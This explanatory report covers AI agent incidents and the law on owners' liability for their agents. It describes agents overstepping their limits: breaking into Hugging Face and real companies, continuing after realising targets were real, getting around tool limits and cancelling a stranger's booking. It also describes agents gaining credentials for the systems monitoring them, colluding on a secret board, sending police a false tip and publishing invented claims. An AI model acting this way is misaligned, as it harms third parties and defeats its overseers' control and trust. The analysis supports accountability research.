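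One detail of the intrusion that matters for personal agents is how persistent the agents were. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exam's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more risks some of them took. A personal agent given an impossible task can also keep trying.

The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated because its task did not cover attacking Hugging Face. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Studies of Moltbook found that agents there hardly changed one another. The difference is probably that the agents in the attack shared a goal and had something to gain from cooperating. Other agents refused to join in, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

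People disagree about whether the agents went rogue. OpenAI describes dangerous actions that no human directed. Geoff Webb, a data scientist at Monash University, said in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that the system "was told to do it, and it did it", and that OpenAI's mistake was to trust the box it had put the system in. Webb spoke in the first days, before OpenAI published the agents' reasoning, which shows that some agents knew their instructions didn't extend to Hugging Face. That counts against Webb, but he is right that the agents had no aim beyond the test. Most already had the correct answer and carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

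For a few weeks, the agents met half of the definition of rogue AI used here. Nobody was directing the intrusion, but OpenAI could stop it once it decided to. OpenAI's control was weaker than this suggests, because the agents had gained access to some of the credentials for the systems that were supposed to catch them.

### What California alleges

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His central factual claim is that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged this to investigators (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*).

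A court hasn't tested any of this, and some of it overlaps with what OpenAI has already admitted:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face and into parts of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's own finding |
| Staff had warnings and testing continued | OpenAI's own finding; it says some signals should have led to an earlier response |
| Nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning live during these tests | OpenAI's own finding; California adds that this broke a public promise |
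| More than 80 losses of control | Allegation, which California attributes to OpenAI's own statements to investigators |
| About 1,200 agents used the secret message board and 700 joined the attack | Allegation |
| OpenAI withheld records of other incidents | Allegation |

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes agents escaping containment more than 80 times, while Arntz writes of lost control, which could include an agent opening a web page it shouldn't have. In July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face case, only a small number of cases in which agents used login details that someone had left exposed on the internet. The count and OpenAI's statement can both be true if most of the 80 incidents were minor. Bonta would reply that nobody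 outside OpenAI can check. He says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He also said OpenAI had been transparent and would keep working with the attorney general's office. In the parts of his reply that Boone quotes, Pusateri doesn't address the number.

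Bonta also rejects the word "rogue". His complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a place it knew was leaky. He is, in effect, alleging neglect. This is a prosecutor's reading, but it fits the dates in OpenAI's own report.

### What Anthropic found in its own logs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them Claude had got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

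The cause was mundane. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. Claude therefore took real companies for practice targets. What happened next depended on the model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.
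- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped piece of software on a public site, having persuaded itself that the site was part of the exercise. Fifteen real systems ran the software in the hour before the site's own security removed it.
- A research prototype broke into a company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped of its own accord.

Anthropic finds the prototype's behaviour encouraging but cautions that three uncontrolled cases prove little. It also considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures.

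The first search missed a fourth intrusion, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The intrusion happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a set of smaller cases. Claude ran commands on someone's server by exploiting a basic flaw, obtained data that was supposed to require a fee or a token, used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and withheld most details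 at the organisations' request.

According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip through a form on a police website. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

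The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't mentioned forms in general. Andrew's agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking through the same kind of gap in its instructions. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, so a model doesn't need to be especially capable to make this sort of mistake.

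Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. An owner could also cut off a personal agent's internet access, but the agent would then be of little use.

### The three sources side by side

| | Loosely held personal agents | Deliberate releases | AI companies' own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
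| Number | Roughly 35,000 to 1.8 million agents; four well-known incidents | A handful in public | Hundreds of millions of transcripts at Anthropic alone; five confirmed intrusions at two companies, and more than 80 alleged losses of control at OpenAI |
| Model | Whatever the owner will pay for, often a cheap one | Models that anyone can buy or download | The strongest, including unreleased prototypes, often without the usual safeguards |
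| Time to discovery | Minutes to a day or so in the known cases | None, because the makers announced them | From days, for Hugging Face, to about seven months |
| Who can stop it | The owner, and usually the model provider | The maker, the host and the model provider | One company, which owns the machines and the model |

AI companies had the strongest models and watched their agents most closely, yet they took longer than the hobbyists to discover what their agents had done. We can conclude less about hobbyists from this than it seems, because the companies' cases include incidents that staff found only by searching old logs, and nobody searches hobbyists' logs that way.

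The numbers are also hard to compare. California's 700 agents took part in a single intrusion, while MJ Rathbun was one program with one victim. Anthropic's first search found one bad run in about 23,500, but those runs were hacking exercises with safeguards off and an open internet connection, so that rate is not a fair estimate for an agent that sorts email. It does give an idea of how much searching it takes to find rare events. If the estimated 400,000 persistent personal agents each ran ten working heartbeats a day, they would produce as many transcripts in four months as Anthropic searched.

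The companies are clearly ahead on capability, but their lead is temporary. Andrew's agent reportedly ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of which had carried out the January intrusion. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to match its prototype soon. Agents that use these models won't necessarily have the same safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. An OpenClaw agent that calls the same model uses its own instructions instead, and nobody seems to have measured how much of that reduction remains.

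Agents that people released on purpose have accomplished the least so far. The companies did not intend to let their agents go, but those agents did the most harm to strangers. Much of what went wrong at the companies would be familiar to an inattentive hobbyist, such as a dismissed alert, a connection that people thought was closed, and logs that nobody read until another company's scandal gave them a reason to. The fact that this happened even to organisations with security teams counts in favour of the neglect view.

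The companies also have a large advantage in keeping their agents' transcripts. Anthropic found a January intrusion in August by having a model read the transcripts it had kept, whereas Rathbun's transcripts were on a machine that its owner deleted.

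## Whether owners are legally responsible for their agents

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion has a known defendant with the money to pay, but the owner of a personal agent may be an anonymous hobbyist. No court seems to have decided whether such an owner has to pay for harm that an agent did unasked, and no statute seems to be written specifically for individuals' agents. Older law still applies. An agent isn't a legal person, so a victim can't sue it, and a court will look for a person or company at fault. The broadest claim against an owner is negligence, which means carelessness that injures somebody.

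### The four elements of negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove four things: the defendant owed them a duty to take care, the defendant breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind that the law compensates. If an owner gives an agent a shell, an email account and a blog, turns off permission prompts and doesn't look at it for a week, anyone the agent harms would have to prove all four to win a negligence claim against the owner.

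Duty is the easiest element of negligence to prove. California makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill about AI. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce similarly concluded in July 2026 that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The taskforce's statements of English law are influential but not binding.

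Whether an owner breached their duty of care depends on what a reasonable owner would have done. American courts often use a test from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that failing to take a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it is less than the chance of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm.

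Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a one in 500 chance each month of doing $10,000 of harm to a stranger. The expected harm is $20 a month. Reading the agent's logs for ten minutes a day takes five hours a month, which costs far more than $20 at any ordinary wage. Approving whatever the agent publishes or sends to strangers might take ten minutes a month, which costs $5 at $30 an hour. That would be worth doing even if the owner caught only half of the harmful messages. On these figures, an owner would be careless to omit the approval step but not to skip the logs.

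The owner could reply that hardly anyone has such a step and that OpenClaw doesn't require one. Courts consider common practice but don't treat it as decisive, because a whole group of people can be careless.

The owner's carelessness must also have caused the harm. The agent MJ Rathbun published its article about Scott Shambaugh overnight, so reading the logs every evening would not have prevented publication. Shambaugh would have a stronger case against the owner for letting the agent publish without approval.

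Many negligence claims would fail because the law mainly compensates injury and damage to property, and compensates hurt feelings or purely financial losses much less readily. A stranger who receives dozens of unwanted messages from somebody's agent has probably suffered no loss for which a court would award damages.

### Whether a surprising act excuses the owner

A defendant isn't liable in negligence for harm that a reasonable person couldn't have foreseen. An owner whose agent did something bizarre would rely on this rule.

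Courts don't require the defendant to have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so the House of Lords allowed the claim.

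The law professor Anat Lior applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when a particular failure is not. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but says it doesn't settle how to divide blame between an owner and a developer. But *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's autonomy can shield defendants from claims based on fault, because it obscures both what was foreseeable and what care was reasonable.

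The result depends on how generally a court frames what the owner had to foresee. Rathbun's owner couldn't have foreseen that particular article, but anyone could foresee that an agent with a blog, a combative personality file and no reviewer might publish something unfair about somebody. The manhole case supports the more general framing, and I think a court would be right to adopt it.

Owners also have less excuse for being surprised by their agents as reports of misbehaviour accumulate. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) appeared on 4 February, six days before Shambaugh rejected the agent's code. By August, ASD was advising individuals not to give agents broad access or decision-making authority, and an Australian owner who does this now is going against official advice.

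An inexperienced owner still has a reasonable defence. *Agents of Chaos* points out that people gradually learned to protect themselves from earlier internet threats but don't yet understand what it means to delegate authority to a persistent agent. That defence would help a retired teacher who followed an installation guide more than it would help Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI.

### Animals, cars, employees and tools

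Lawyers have no precedents about agents, so they compare agents with things the law already covers, and the choice of comparison can decide a case. The table assumes that the victim can prove a loss that the law recognises.

| The agent is like | Usual rule | Rathbun's owner | Andrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | The user answers for careless use, the maker for defects | Liable if the setup was careless | Liable if the request or setup was careless |
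| A lent car | The lender is liable if they should have known the driver was unfit | Probably liable, given the personality file | Depends on what he knew about its earlier behaviour |
| A pet dog | Under the traditional rule, the owner is liable once they know it is dangerous | Perhaps not for a first attack | Perhaps, since it had already got round the gym's rules |
| A wild animal | The owner is liable however careful they were | Liable | Liable |
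| An employee | The employer is liable for wrongs done in the course of the job | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| An independent contractor | The client usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |

The dog comparison is harder to apply to what an owner knows, because thousands of agents run the same model. One dog's bite is little evidence of how other dogs will behave, but if one agent cancels a stranger's booking, people who read about it and own an agent running the same model arguably know that theirs might do the same.

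Treating an agent like an employee would be best for victims, because an employer can be liable without having done anything wrong. English law probably rules this out, since an agent is not a legal person. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce concluded that a party can be liable for another's wrongs only if the other is a legal person.

Yao draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison. Employers aren't liable when an employee departs from their work to pursue their own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao argues that an agent that replaces its owner's goal with another is on a frolic, so the developer is liable instead of the owner. An agent that keeps the owner's goal but chooses its own methods is more like an independent contractor, and here too Yao would often hold responsible whoever gave it dangerous abilities without limits.

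Unlike a human contractor, an agent cannot carry insurance or be sued, and it can only sometimes refuse a job. Treating it as a contractor would also protect owners most when they gave the fewest instructions. Yao partly avoids this problem by basing an owner's liability on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

A tool and a lent car seem to be the better comparisons for an agent, because both focus on the owner's choices. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) roughly treats AI as a tool, with manufacturers responsible for defects and users for negligent use, and argues that existing law already has the basic means to deal with AI accidents.

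### The article about Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh's most natural claim would be defamation, which covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation and reach at least one other person. Calling a volunteer insecure is probably an opinion, which American law protects. The invented details the agent presented as fact are a better basis for a claim.

In the United States, he would have to prove at least negligence if he is a private person. If he is a public figure, he would have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A court might treat a maintainer of widely used software as a public figure in a dispute about that software, though people don't become public figures just because somebody attacked them.

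This distinction matters a lot when the owner hasn't read the article. Failing to check what the agent published counts against the owner under the negligence standard, but mostly helps the owner under the actual malice standard, because it's hard to doubt a statement one has never seen. However, a court can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as actual malice, and Shambaugh could point to the owner's habit of telling the agent not to ask.

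His case is stronger for the days after publication, because the owner knew about the article by then and left it online. In 1952 a California court allowed a claim against tavern owners who had failed to remove a defamatory message from a toilet wall after being told about it. Nobody seems to have tested that rule on a blog that an agent wrote.

Under English law, the person suing doesn't generally have to prove fault, but the defendant must count as a publisher. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce would ask whether someone "participated in, or authorised" the publication. It thinks this is more likely if they reviewed the AI's text beforehand or deployed the AI to publish statements in the course of business. Rathbun's owner did neither, but did authorise the blog. This approach may discourage owners from reading their agents' drafts, because reading a draft and letting it through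 makes them more likely to count as publishers.

Shambaugh would also have to find the owner. In the United States he could sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order GitHub, the hosting company or the model providers to identify their customer. Courts often require some evidence that the claim is sound before ordering this, to protect anonymous speech. The owner paid for a server and several models, so billing records probably exist. In many states Shambaugh would have to sue within a year of publication.

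Proving who wrote the article would be harder, because the owner deleted the machine. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the missing logs. That would be harsh here, because Shambaugh had asked the owner to shut the agent down. An owner in this position should stop the agent but keep its files.

### The gym booking

If Andrew had knowingly cancelled a stranger's reservation to move up the waiting list, he might have committed a crime. Australia's federal Criminal Code punishes unauthorised changes to restricted data with up to two years in prison. A person can "cause" such a change by substantially contributing to it, which Andrew arguably did. But the person must also intend the change and know that it is unauthorised, and Andrew learned of the cancellation only afterwards. The charge might also fail because the offence covers only data behind an access control,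 and the booking software did not check who was cancelling.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls this kind of result a responsibility gap. The user didn't intend the crime, the developer didn't foresee it, and the agent has no mind in the legal sense. There is no gap if the owner orders the act. English law treats someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime as the perpetrator, and using an agent instead would hardly be a better defense. The gap also narrows once the owner knows what the agent does, so a second request to move up the list would have put Andrew in a much worse position.

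A civil claim doesn't require criminal intent. The gym could argue that Andrew broke his membership terms, depending on their wording, and breach of contract generally doesn't require fault. The stranger could claim negligence, arguing that the cancellation was foreseeable because the agent had already got round the limit on advance bookings. Andrew would reply that the gym's software was partly to blame, and settling the dispute would cost far more than the missed class.

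### What recent statutes change

California's AB 316 has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI, including hobbyists. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can't argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm but can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If sued, Rathbun's owner couldn't argue that the agent acted alone. The owner could still argue that nobody would have expected the agent to do what it did, which is a narrower argument that uses much of the same evidence.

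The law therefore rules out one defense but does not make owners automatically liable. The committee knew of no defendant who had used that defense successfully. Air Canada made a similar argument when it told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, and the airline had to pay $812.02.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply AI and on "deployers", who use it. It exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities from the deployers' duties. This covers most owners of personal agents, but not someone who runs the same agent for a business. The exemption has a limited effect because most of the Act's substantive duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those used in the administration of justice (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).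 The EU has also postponed those duties, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by a defective product, which now includes software, claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. In principle, that leaves out software that a non-profit gives away, so OpenClaw's foundation would probably be exempt. A company that builds OpenClaw into a product and sells it could be liable for the product's defects.

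The directive also covers only certain losses, including injury, damaged property and the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The deletion of hundreds of personal emails might qualify, but damage to Shambaugh's reputation or a lost place in a class would not. The directive applies to makers rather than users, so a victim who wants money from an owner still depends on each country's ordinary law. The EU proposed a separate directive on AI liability but dropped it.

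### Proposals for reform

Strict liability would make owners pay for harm however careful they had been. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes applying it to whoever deploys a model, by analogy with liability for farm animals. Krook suggests strict criminal liability for users where the risk is common knowledge. One advantage of strict liability over negligence is that owners would have to consider how many agents to run as well as how carefully to run each one. Someone with 88 agents would face 88 times the expected liability of someone with one.

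The obvious objection to strict liability for owners is that it punishes people who did nothing wrong, including those whose agents a criminal hijacked. Courts are also unlikely to introduce it without legislation. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. An amateur owner would be a more sympathetic defendant than an AI maker.

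Registering agents would help victims find the owners. *Agents of Chaos* cites proposals for identifiers that trace each agent to a responsible person. But a public register would threaten the privacy of people with harmless agents, and anyone can remove an identifier from open-source software. Model providers and hosting companies already have billing records for most agents, so a rule about when they must disclose a customer's name might work almost as well and intrude less on privacy.

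Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would help victims of owners who can't pay. Yao reports that an insurer began offering AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026, and suggests lower premiums for systems with good safeguards and logs. But no insurer seems to have published terms for an individual's agent. A standard American homeowner's policy covers accidental injury and property damage, but usually covers defamation only with an add-on. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes the pricing of autonomous acts as unsettled and gives Summer Yue's deleted emails as an example. Insurers would need claims data, which hardly exists. Owners who skip permission prompts might also not buy insurance.

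Yao would put more of the duty on the people who design agents. A "reasonable agent" would ask before doing anything irreversible, expensive or likely to affect other people. It would also show how certain it is, check regularly that it is still pursuing the owner's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly change. Under this standard, an owner's general permission to send replies wouldn't excuse a design that let the agent publish damaging factual claims about a stranger.

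This fits the known cases well, because both Andrew's agent and Rathbun would have had to ask for confirmation. But Yao concedes that users may get used to confirmation requests and approve them automatically, as Claude Code users often seem to do. Owners of OpenClaw agents could also delete the checks from their copies, and volunteers may stop giving software away if they risk a lawsuit. A reasonable compromise would be to turn the checks on by default and let owners switch them off. This would also help victims, because switching off a clearly explained safeguard is good evidence that the owner was careless.

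### Whether liability would make owners watch

The threat of a lawsuit changes owners' behaviour only if they expect to lose one. In the illustration above, an agent caused an expected $20 of harm a month and an approval step cost $5 a month. If only one victim in twenty identifies the owner, sues and collects, the owner's expected liability is $1 a month, so an owner who cares only about money will skip the approval step. Expected liability would be even lower for owners with few assets.

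Some rules also favour owners who don't monitor their agents. Computer-crime offences often require knowledge, as does actual malice in defamation law, and English courts may more readily treat an owner who reviews an agent's text as its publisher. Under negligence law, however, failing to check can itself be a breach of duty. A lawyer would probably advise an owner to set firm limits in advance and never ignore a problem they notice.

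Liability doesn't influence owners who have died or forgotten their agents. An owner who stops paying attention is still responsible for a careless setup, and a victim could claim against a dead owner's estate, but this wouldn't stop the agent. Model providers and hosting companies could stop it, and they are easier to find and better able to pay. According to Whittaker, the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are unlikely in most circumstances to be liable for uses they couldn't foresee. A provider that kept serving an agent after receiving a complaint about it would have more trouble arguing that it couldn't foresee the problem.
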